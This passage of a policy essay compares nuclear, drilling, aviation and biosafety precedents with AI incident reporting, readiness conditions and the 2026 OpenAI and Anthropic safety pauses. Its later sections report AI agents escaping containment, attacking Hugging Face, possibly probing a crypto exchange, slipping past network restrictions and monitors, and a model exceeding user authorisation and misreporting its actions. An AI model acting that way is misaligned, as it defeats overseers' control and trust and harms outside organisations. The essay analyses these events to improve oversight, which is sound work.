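Governments cannot help with an emergency that a company keeps to itself, and several now require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act directs these reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act also requires incident reports, and CPO Magazine reports that Illinois has passed a bill with its own reporting deadline. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines in days.

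| Place | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours |
| Illinois | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

These are upper limits, and a company can call for help at once. But if it waits the full 72 hours, it will have taken 48 times as long as the agent in the invented timeline took to publish the medical records. The time allowed also starts only when the company learns of the incident or establishes that one has happened.

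How reporting rules define an incident matters as much as their deadlines. California counts the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. That harm may come long after the theft or loss of control has become irreversible. The EU code is more useful because it covers the theft of weights as a cybersecurity breach in its own right, including cases in which the model copies itself out. However, its five-day reporting deadline could still give thieves time to make many copies.

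Reports are more likely to help with slow emergencies and with the next fast one. If one company discovers that its agents can escape through a common type of software, officials can warn every other company that uses it. OpenAI has a voluntary disclosure policy, under which any employee can propose an incident for publication and an internal safety group settles disagreements. OpenAI also investigates failures of its safeguards even when they do no harm. This can reveal near misses that the law does not cover, but the company still decides what the public learns.

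### Calling another country

A model could also escape onto computers in a country whose government is unaware of it. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel between their governments for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Amodei, who had called for cooperation with China on AI safety, welcomed the channel as an incident reporting hotline.

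If an American model were running in a Chinese data centre, American officials could not switch it off, but they could use a direct channel to tell their Chinese counterparts where to look. A call could also keep China from mistaking a cyberattack by a runaway American model for a deliberate attack by the US government. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, which would matter if one side suspected an attack.

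The hotline would save time only if somebody with enough authority answered it and believed the caller. A government may hesitate to call because doing so admits that it has lost control of something, and the government that answers may suspect a trick to get it to shut down its own computers. Officials could reduce these problems by agreeing beforehand on what a caller must disclose and what evidence would be enough to act on. Mengesha's proposed registry of response plans would do something similar for companies and agencies within a country.

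In 2024 the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two tabletop exercises with AI companies and other organisations on security incidents involving AI systems, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. Talking through an imaginary attack teaches people whom to call, but it does not show how long they would take to wake up, agree and act. A company could measure that with an unannounced drill at two in the morning that ended only when a real computing job had stopped.

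## Whether emergency readiness should be a condition for operating

A company may choose not to hold unannounced drills because they cost money and interrupt paid work. A regulator can change that decision by refusing permission to operate until the company has shown that it can respond to an emergency. American nuclear regulators have done this since 1980, and offshore drillers have had to show since the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 that they can get equipment to contain a blowout.

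The rule gives the company a financial reason to prepare. In an earlier example, emergency drills cost a company £5 million more than it gained from them. Suppose the company has a finished plant that would earn £1 million a day, but can't open it without the drills. If holding them brings the opening forward by more than five days, the company profits from them.

### The American rules of 1980

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission recommended that no new nuclear plant get an operating licence until the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had approved its state's emergency plan. States with plants already running would have to improve their plans by strict deadlines. The Commission also wanted FEMA to check whether governments could carry out their plans, and wanted local communities to have enough money and technical help to write theirs.

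Under rules that took effect in November 1980, the NRC can license a plant only if it finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. FEMA judges the off-site plans, but the NRC makes the final decision, so FEMA has less power than the Commission proposed.

The rules set two planning zones. Within about 10 miles of the plant, people might have to shelter or leave to avoid a passing radioactive cloud. Within about 50 miles, the main concern is contaminated food, milk and water. The plant's staff must be able to notify state and local governments within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. Officials need sirens or other equipment that can alert people in the inner zone within about 15 minutes of deciding to warn them.

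The plant and surrounding governments must also practice the emergency plan together before the reactor runs at full power, and generally every two years after that. If the NRC finds serious gaps at a running plant and nobody fixes them within four months, it decides whether to shut the plant down.

The Commission had warned that no single plan with fixed distances and fixed responses could be adequate, since a small leak and a broken containment require different actions. The NRC partly followed this advice. It fixed the size of the zones, but chose that size after considering a range of accidents, and it has plant staff classify each emergency by severity so that officials can match their response to it.

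Nobody can say how many lives these rules have saved, because no American plant has had a large release since they took effect. But the rules made plant owners and governments prepare together, which few had done when preparation was optional.

### The plant that never opened

The Long Island Lighting Company spent more than $5 billion on the Shoreham reactor, on the north shore of Long Island about 60 miles east of Manhattan. Under the new rules, the company needed a workable evacuation plan. Suffolk County began to write one, but in February 1983 its legislature concluded that no plan could protect residents and refused to participate further. Governor Mario Cuomo sided with the county.

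Their objection was serious. Long Island is narrow, so people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to reach the mainland. Many residents well outside the 10-mile zone would probably have left too, filling the same roads.

The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would do the work the county refused to do. New York courts ruled that a private company had no legal power to do some of this work, such as directing traffic. In February 1986 the company held an exercise without the state or the county, and an NRC licensing board later found that the exercise had revealed fundamental flaws in the plan.

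In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that a refusal would no longer automatically prevent a plant from operating. The agency would assume that in a real emergency officials would do their best to protect people and would generally follow the company's plan. Most officials probably would, but people who have never practised a plan are likely to carry it out slowly and badly. The change therefore weakened the veto by accepting less evidence of readiness.

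It came too late for Shoreham. In early 1989 the company agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar and recover much of its cost from electricity customers. The NRC granted a full-power licence that April anyway, but the plant never sold any electricity. Massachusetts also refused to take part in planning for Seabrook, a plant just over the border in New Hampshire. The NRC licensed Seabrook in 1990 based on its operator's own plan, and the plant went into operation.

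Critics of a readiness condition see Shoreham as proof that it lets opponents veto a plant they dislike for other reasons. But if the county was right about the roads, the rule worked as intended by stopping a plant whose neighbours could not have escaped. A refusal to plan looks the same in both cases, but regulators could tell them apart by asking an objecting government which part of the plan would fail, and then testing that part.

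The dispute was much more expensive because the county reached its conclusion when the plant was nearly complete, and refusing to let it operate would waste billions of dollars. If regulators had settled the question of evacuation before construction, the company could have chosen another site.

### Tokai No. 2 and Onagawa

Japan's nuclear regulator reviews the plant itself, while prefectures and towns write the evacuation plans. Residents who think a plan will not work have therefore gone to court.

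The best-known case concerns Tokai No. 2, a nuclear reactor about 110 kilometres from Tokyo. In March 2021 the Mito District Court ruled that the reactor should not run because there was no adequate plan to evacuate nearly a million people, AP (2021) reported. The court granted the order to 79 of the 224 plaintiffs and dismissed the claims of the rest. The nuclear regulator had already approved the restart, according to JURIST's *Japan court blocks reopening of remodeled aging nuclear power plant* (2021).

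The court relied on defence in depth, treating evacuation as a separate level of protection, so a good design could not make up for its absence. Ban, in *Judgement Handed down in Tokai Daini NPP Lawsuit*, quotes the judges' finding that the area was "still far removed from having a realistic evacuation plan". Ban co-directs a group critical of nuclear power and thinks an effective plan is impossible with 940,000 people living within 30 kilometres. The court objected to the state of the preparations and did not find that an effective plan was impossible.

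The plant's owner appealed to the Tokyo High Court. According to the industry association JAIF, the owner argued that the plan was still being written and that it was too early for a court to judge it. Japanese law did not guarantee that the plant would stay shut until the plan was ready, which weakens this argument.

Tokai No. 2 has not run since 2011, and evacuation is no longer the only obstacle to restarting it. In 2023 builders found gaps in the concrete foundations of a sea wall. 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期 防潮堤の設計変更で2年2か月遅れ* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that the owner has postponed completion of its safety work from December 2026 to February 2029 and has set no date for loading fuel. The delay gives local governments more than two extra years to finish their evacuation plans.

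Another Japanese court later allowed a reactor to run despite similar complaints. Sixteen people living near the Onagawa plant argued that its evacuation plan would fail because officials could not open the checkpoints where staff would test cars for contamination, and the promised buses would not arrive. They calculated that 33,734 vehicles would have to pass through one checkpoint, which would take more than 23 days at one minute per vehicle.

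The Sendai High Court agreed that evacuation is the fifth level of defence, and that an ineffective evacuation plan would imply a concrete danger to residents. But a council of national and local officials had confirmed that this plan was specific and reasonable. The court therefore required the residents to describe a particular release of radioactive material and show that the plan would fail if it happened. The residents lost because they had not done this.

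The court had a point, because no plan can cope with every imaginable accident, and requiring one would in effect ban nuclear power. It also makes sense to leave some choices until the emergency, such as which road to use when an earthquake has damaged another. But the court accepted that officials could also leave the number of buses and the running of the checkpoints until then. With four lanes instead of one, the residents' 23 days would fall to just under six. Officials can open a checkpoint and count the cars beforehand to find out whether the lanes, equipment and staff exist.

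### Promises instead of conditions

The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant shows that a reactor can begin operating before promised emergency preparations are finished. Before accepting a restart in December 2025, Niigata Prefecture asked the national government to confirm its plans on seven matters, including evacuation roads and shelters. Unit 6 began commercial operation the following April. 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026) reports that by 18 September 2026 the prefecture had finished none of the 88 road improvements needed, with 81 still at the survey or design stage and seven under construction. The prefecture aims to complete 82 per cent by March 2030.

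About 416,000 people live within 30 kilometres of the plant. They already have roads to leave by, and workers have reinforced the bridges against collapse. The improvements would widen narrow stretches, hold back landslides and clear snow, which could otherwise block an evacuation. The prefecture asked for these improvements, so there is a good case for finishing at least the most important ones before the reactor starts.

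Waiting for all 88 would have kept the plant closed for years, though, and each year without it means more fuel used, more money spent and probably more pollution. A regulator could instead list the few improvements people would need to leave in time, require those before start-up, and set deadlines for the rest. The American four-month rule does something similar for plants that are already running.

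### Smaller reactors and smaller zones

Designers of small modular reactors, which factories would build in sections for assembly on site, object to a condition that treats every reactor alike. Their reactors contain less radioactive material, and many would remove heat by natural processes, without pumps. Some would heat nearby homes, which is impractical if they must be far from towns.

A zone's radius strongly affects how many residents need protection, because area grows with the square of the radius. A zone with a 10-mile radius covers about 314 square miles, while one with a quarter-mile radius covers about 0.2. At 300 people per square mile, about 94,000 residents would need protection in the larger zone and about 60 in the smaller one.

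Since December 2023, NRC rules have let small and other new reactors use an emergency planning zone scaled to the hazard. The zone must cover the area where people could receive more than 10 millisieverts over four days, roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan, and where protecting them would require prompt action planned in advance. If that area ends at the site boundary, the NRC does not require the off-site radiological plans that FEMA would otherwise review. Neighbouring governments then lose the kind of veto used at Shoreham, because there is no off-site plan for them to refuse to join.

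This is closer to the Kemeny Commission's advice than the fixed zones were, since the Commission wanted planners to assess the accidents that could happen at each plant. Whether this approach is safe depends on the assessment. The IAEA's advisory group addressed this in INSAG-28 (2024), a supplement to its 1996 report on defence in depth. The group accepts that some designs might not need the usual measures against a melting core if a thorough analysis shows that the core cannot melt. But it does not extend this reasoning to Level 5, which protects society and should allow for mistakes in the analysis of the earlier levels. Off-site measures could be minor where the possible release is minor, but designers should not conclude that they can "eliminate" a level.

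Some designers estimate that their reactors are about ten times less likely than large new plants to have a major release. Suppose the estimate is one in ten million a year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is one in 100,000. The overall chance is then

(0.99 × 0.0000001) + (0.01 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.0000002,

or one in five million. Half the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. The advisory group had already warned in 1996 that such tiny probabilities are difficult to validate.

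A site with several small reactors may need a larger emergency planning zone than a site with one. If an accident in one reactor would give people at the site fence a dose of 8 millisieverts, the zone can end there, but an earthquake that damages six reactors at once could give them 48. INSAG-28 therefore calls for planners to analyse the whole site, including causes that could make several reactors fail together.

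A designer can justify a smaller emergency planning zone by showing either that the reactor contains too little material to do much harm or that a harmful release is very unlikely. The first argument is much stronger because it holds even if every safeguard fails.

### A readiness condition for AI

The following sketch is original. It applies the nuclear cases to frontier AI and does not come from an existing law or a company's policy. The numbers are illustrative. Before releasing a model above some level of capability, a developer would have to show four things:

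1. **Someone can decide.** A named person with authority to halt or withdraw the model is on duty at every hour, with a named deputy. An outside tester calls without warning, and one of them answers within five minutes.
2. **The halt works in time.** The tester triggers a realistic alarm at a time the staff do not know. They have to detect it, decide and stop a real job within an hour.
3. **Other organisations have practised.** The developer, its cloud provider, the responsible government agency and at least one customer that depends on the model rehearse an emergency together. The customer actually switches to a substitute.
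4. **People in danger get a warning.** The developer sends a test message to customers, other developers and cyber defenders, and most of them acknowledge it within an hour.

AI has a clear advantage over nuclear power in the timed test, because developers can repeat it far more often. Suppose a company's halt procedure fails one time in ten. It would still pass ten tests in a row about 35 per cent of the time, but 29 in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. At one exercise every two years, a reactor would take nearly six decades to complete 29. An AI developer could complete them in a month, but it would be better to spread them out, because staff who expected a test every day would be unusually alert.

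A model may attack organisations that are not the developer's customers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The developer therefore needs both a customer list and a way to warn organisations it has never dealt with, probably through a national cybersecurity agency. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so a condition on release alone would have come too late. The first two requirements should apply before a company tests a dangerous model or lets its staff use it.

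The requirements could grow with the hazard, as emergency planning zones do for small reactors. A developer might ask for lighter requirements because its model cannot do much harm, or because its filters almost always stop the model from doing harm. A regulator following the reasoning used for small reactors should give much more weight to the first reason, because someone may get around the filters, and the emergency response would then have to cope with everything the model can do.

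Shoreham shows the risk of requiring a joint exercise. A rival cloud provider or an overstretched agency could block a developer's release by not taking part. The regulator could give partners 60 days to join the exercise or explain in writing which part of the plan would fail. If they did neither, someone else could play their role. The regulator would have to treat that exercise as weaker evidence, and might allow only a limited release until the real partners had practised.

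### What laws and companies require now

Current rules contain parts of this condition, but leave most of the testing to the companies.

| Requirement | Nearest existing rule or practice | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | The EU code of practice asks companies to assign responsibility for managing risks | An unannounced call to check that someone answers |
| A timed halt | OpenAI aims to resolve the most serious alarms within 30 minutes and to stop a job within 35 seconds of the order | An outside test that the company must pass before release |
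| A joint exercise | The US cybersecurity agency held two voluntary tabletop exercises in 2024 | A real shutdown, with customers taking part |
| A warning to those in danger | Several laws require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities | A tested way to reach the people and organisations at risk |

California requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to follow what they publish. A company can meet this requirement with a well-written document, much as the Onagawa plan satisfied the officials who reviewed it. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, came closer to a readiness condition. It would have barred developers from starting to train a large model until they were able to shut it down promptly, but the governor vetoed it.

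OpenAI's timetable is stricter than anything in these laws, but the company sets it and judges its own compliance. A real incident in September 2026 showed how slowly its staff would stop an agent. An outside test might have shown this earlier.

Companies could still learn to pass the tests without becoming ready. Stopping a research job at night is easier than withdrawing a product that hospitals depend on, so a developer would prefer to practise stopping research jobs. The tester should choose both what to halt and when, and sometimes pick the product the company would least like to lose, after checking that customers have a safe substitute.

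Developers who publish their models' weights cannot meet the condition, because they cannot halt other people's copies. A regulator could reject every such model above the threshold, which would end the open release of the most capable systems. Or it could ask for evidence that harm would stay limited without a halt. For example, defenders might already have used a similar model to find and fix the weaknesses the new one could exploit. The second option preserves more of the benefits of open models, but nobody could withdraw the model if the evidence proved wrong.

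## What pauses for study have achieved

A company that fails a readiness test has to stop until it can pass, and whether stopping helps depends on what people do during the pause. Governments and companies have halted dangerous work often enough to compare the results. A useful comparison covers which work stopped and which continued, what people studied, what had to happen before work resumed, what changed, and what was lost by stopping.

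### Deepwater drilling in 2010

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. The well, under about 5,000 feet of water, then leaked oil for 87 days because nobody had equipment ready to close it at that depth. BP lowered a large steel box over the leak, but icy crystals of gas and water clogged it. Pumping heavy mud into the well failed too. While the oil was leaking, engineers prepared a capping stack, a set of valves that fits on top of a well, and in July it stopped the flow.

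If the oil flowed at a constant rate, fitting a capping stack after 21 days would have limited the spill to about a quarter (21/87) of its actual size, but it could not have saved the 11 workers who died.

In late May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar halted new deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. Existing wells kept producing oil. Companies that serviced the rigs sued, and on 22 June a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the order. He found that the department had not explained why one rig's failure justified stopping all the others. He also objected that a department report had wrongly implied its expert reviewers supported the halt. On 12 July, Salazar issued a new order in which he explained his reasons more fully and named three subjects to settle: drilling safety, blowout containment and spill response.

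Salazar ended the halt on 12 October, seven weeks early, after his department had issued new drilling rules. But each company had to show that it could get equipment to contain a blowout at its own well, and the first deepwater permit came only on 28 February 2011. The formal pause lasted less than five months, but the equipment requirement kept new drilling stopped for about nine. By then four large oil companies had committed $1 billion to a shared containment system, and the first version was ready. In a 2012 drill, a crew lowered a capping stack through nearly 7,000 feet of water and tested it under pressure. The drill was good evidence that the equipment worked, though the crew did not have to fit it over a well that was pouring out oil.

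Engineers could have built all this while drilling went on, so the pause was not necessary for learning. But it gave companies a strong reason to hurry, and it prevented a second blowout while the ships and crews that might have responded were busy with the first. The government estimated that the pause might temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs in the region.

### Twenty months without the 737 MAX

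Boeing's 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor led a flight-control program to push the nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to override the program and let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing rewrote it. The FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's expected 45-year life, or one every three years if spread evenly. The second crash came 19 weeks after the first, when airlines had fewer than 400 of the planes, so the estimate was probably much too low.

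The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had done so. Boeing kept building the plane until January 2020 and parked about 400 that it could not deliver. Meanwhile, reviewers found hazards that had played no part in the crashes. In a simulator, FAA pilots found that a fault in a flight computer could also push the nose down, and that an ordinary crew might not recover in time. Boeing then made the plane's two flight computers check each other. A later audit found wires close enough together to cause a dangerous short circuit.

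Boeing repeatedly expected the 737 MAX to return within months. In December 2019 the head of the FAA told the company that its timetable was unrealistic. When the agency lifted the grounding order in November 2020, it published a list of checkable requirements for each plane, including new software that compared both sensors, rerouted wiring, a sensor test and a test flight. Pilots also needed simulator training. Regulators, rather than Boeing, judged whether the requirements had been met. European regulators did their own review and waited two months longer.

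By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the 737 MAX grounding at more than $18 billion. After the plane returned to service, no crash like the first two occurred in the next three years of flying. But the 20-month study dealt with the plane's design and its pilots, and it did little to correct mistakes on the assembly line. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it in place.

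### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

In gain-of-function research, virologists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them more dangerous. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 American government laboratories disclosed several accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious through the air. It also asked scientists with other funding to stop such experiments voluntarily.

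The halt was broader than it needed to be. According to Francis Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health, the halt initially covered 21 projects, and the agency later made exceptions for ten. Some scientists working on MERS, for example, needed to adapt the virus to mice so they could test treatments.

The government commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits, and the firm's report ran to more than 1,000 pages. The firm had to borrow rates of human error from other industries because nobody had good figures for biological laboratories. The government could have used the pause to collect those figures, but it did not make collecting them a condition for ending the pause. In January 2017 the White House said an agency could resume funding once it had adopted a suitable procedure for reviewing risky projects, and the health department did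 so that December.

The three-year funding pause ended when officials met its stated condition, which required only that a review procedure exist. Nobody had to show that laboratories had become safer, and the pause did not settle which experiments were worth the risk. In the first few years of the new review, the department put only three projects through it, and critics complained that the department kept the reviewers' names and reasoning secret. In 2023 the government's audit office found that the policy did not say clearly enough which research it covered. President Trump ordered another funding pause in May 2025.

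### Six measures by two AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic took six measures in 2026 that people loosely call pauses.

| Measure | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests | New security standards for each kind of work |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Public products | A confirmed fix and more attempts to break the defences |
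| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Work on other models | None, because the company cancelled the release |
| Anthropic, releases | General release of new frontier models | Internal use and research | Better misuse classifiers |
| Anthropic, next model | Pretraining, from November until at least January | Other research | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Using it for safety and security work | 14 days |

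Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Misuse classifiers are programs that detect dangerous requests or answers.

### OpenAI's summer pause

The first halt came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and early signs suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety rules had committed it to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused any development for safety reasons.

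Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each kind of work could safely resume. This resembled the rule for American deepwater wells, which required each operator to qualify for its own permit. On 18 August a significant amount of Astra work was still on hold, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, until smaller runs produced more evidence that the model would behave acceptably.

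OpenAI used the pause to isolate its experiments more strictly from the internet and from one another. It also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the activities it thought riskiest. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, an expense that will continue long after the pause. The company also reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure.

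These changes had clear aims, but OpenAI did not say in August how much evidence would be enough to start the largest run. It was also revising the safety rules that had called for the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is a good reason to revise it, but a company that rewrites its rules while they bind it can easily make them more convenient for itself.

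### A second escape

By early September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. On 20 September another agent, which should have had no internet access, found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the August improvements had been insufficient. OpenAI had designed them so that a single failure would not let a model reach the internet, but within five weeks of announcing them it had found a gap that let an agent do so.

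The monitoring did better, alerting staff within minutes. But the automatic shutdown then failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, and someone had to stop the agent by hand hours later. The September incident tested three safeguards that OpenAI had worked on or relied on over the summer, and only detection worked as intended. This was a single test, though, and the monitor may have missed other incidents. The research organisation Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and Kahn reports that OpenAI had not replied to questions about it.

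This time OpenAI stated its exit criteria during the pause. It would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and after more red-teaming of its defences. It also decided to stop training the model that had escaped and to start again with changes to the model's alignment. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company still launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the same week that its training was paused.

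The halt lasted 11 days. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as a goal to work towards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks after training resumed, describes the technical changes. The company now trains frontier models in an offline imitation of the outside world, with several barriers around it, and uses its strongest models to look for ways out.

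Those models found some weaknesses. They escaped from virtual machines that OpenAI had strengthened, discovered new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Because OpenAI looked for weaknesses that no accident had yet revealed, this is better evidence than a statement that the gap is closed, but the number of undiscovered weaknesses is still unknown.

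There is a way to estimate that number, which could make "more red-teaming" a measurable condition. Suppose two teams search separately, and one finds 20 weaknesses while the other finds 15, including ten that the first team also found. The second team has found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it has probably found about half of all of them. This suggests a total of

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

The teams have found 25 different weaknesses between them, so about five remain. A developer could keep searching until the estimate fell below one. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. Two similar AI models would tend to miss the same hard-to-find weaknesses, which would make the estimate too low.

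### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In tests, however, it did worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorised and at accurately reporting what it had done, as safety head Saachi Jain explained in Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The two faults are especially dangerous together, because a user who gets a false report may not discover that the model has exceeded its instructions.

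Unlike the training pauses, this decision has a fairly clear result. OpenAI tested a product, found that it fell short, and did not release it to users. OpenAI also compared the new model with an earlier one, which is easier than deciding how safe a model must be in absolute terms. But the comparison is a weak standard if the earlier model was not safe enough.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation delayed a better model by roughly a month. The release does not establish that the delay removed the faults. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily correct the underlying cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement extended beyond those tests.

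### Anthropic's delays

In August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and said a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. On 30 November it announced three delays. The longest postponed the pretraining of its next model, because Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Dario Amodei said no security incident had caused this delay.

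Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The total is weak evidence of how much harder the weights are to steal, since some issues may have been trivial and others serious. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. These transfers may matter more than the delay itself, since extra time achieves little without staff to do the work.

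The halt to general releases has the vaguest condition for ending. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the halt is meant to keep safety and security measures in step with the pace of development. Anthropic will lift it when its misuse classifiers improve, a condition that any improvement would meet. A firmer condition might be that skilled testers, given a fixed number of hours, get dangerous help in no more than one in 1,000 attempts.

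Meanwhile, Anthropic still uses unreleased models itself. The Record reported in December that, on the day of the announcement, the company published new cryptography results that an unreleased model had found.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" given how close together the American companies are, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Lifland disagrees about its effect on AI progress. His team's model suggests that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because, while one pretraining run waits, staff can improve the methods for the next one and train existing models further.

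His estimate for the 14-day wait is larger. If Anthropic maintained the wait while AI became far more capable, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The effect accumulates because the wait repeats with each important new model, while the pretraining delay happens once. Like Häggström's simpler figure of 84 days, these estimates depend on guesses about how AI will develop, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

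If Lifland is roughly right, a six-week delay does little to slow AI down but may be a good way to secure a model. Anthropic gets at least 42 days of extra security work before pretraining begins and loses perhaps three days of progress. That trade would be so favourable that it would be hard to explain why the company had not made it before. But if the delay loses Anthropic a large part of its lead, as Amodei suggests, it also does more to slow the development of dangerous AI.

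### Prevention, response or time

The measures differ in what would remain if the companies went back to full speed tomorrow.

| Measure | What it adds | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's isolated, offline training | Prevention | Stronger barriers, but its own models found ways through some of them |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | Faster response | An alert within 15 minutes in September |
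| OpenAI's central halt system | Faster response | OpenAI says it stops a job within 35 seconds of an order |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | Prevention | A model with known faults did not reach users |
| Anthropic's classifiers and security work | Prevention | 18,000 fixes, but no published measure of the reduction in risk |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Time for prevention | Staff transfers under way, results not due until January |
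| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Time, and practice at waiting | Too new to judge |

A pause can be useful even if it only provides more time. During a two-week pause, Anthropic's staff might discover that a new model deceives them before they let it help build the next one. But the pause ends on schedule whether or not they have checked for deception.

The AI companies have so far built almost entirely internal response capacity. Faster alerts and halts do not help a hospital that has to switch to another model, or an agency trying to trace copies in foreign data centres. Neither company made a joint exercise with outsiders a condition for resuming. The drilling halt is the best precedent for such a condition, because new deepwater wells had to wait for equipment that is useful only after prevention fails.

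### Motives and enforcement

Some outsiders suspect that the companies had other reasons to slow down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that while OpenAI was discussing a voluntary slowdown in September, it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing some training could free computers for paying customers. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and the shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market next opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's offices to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

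None of this shows that the safety reasons were false. A share price can rise for many reasons in one morning, and a company can want both safer models and more computing power. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely, finds that it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice because of outside pressure. Motive also matters less when outsiders can check the result. For example, an oil company that rented a capping stack only to get its permit could still use it to seal a well.

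The AI pauses fall furthest short of the earlier ones in outside checking. The FAA could keep Boeing's planes on the ground even after Boeing thought they were ready. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, what to fix and whether it had fixed it, and Anthropic will decide whether its own classifiers are good enough. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, compared releasing a model that had failed its safety tests to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that people debated it at all. For cars, though, a regulator can order a recall. Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but wanted independent oversight of how the company had reached it. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more interested in enforceable rules than in slowing down, and complained that less changed as companies talked more about slowing.

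Regulators can also get a pause wrong, as the New Orleans court found in 2010. Salazar's second order stayed in force long enough to serve its purpose, partly because he had to explain it better. A company that pauses voluntarily does not have to convince a judge, so it can stop work within hours in an emergency, but it can also resume just as quickly. Voluntary action is therefore a better way to start a pause than to decide when to end one.

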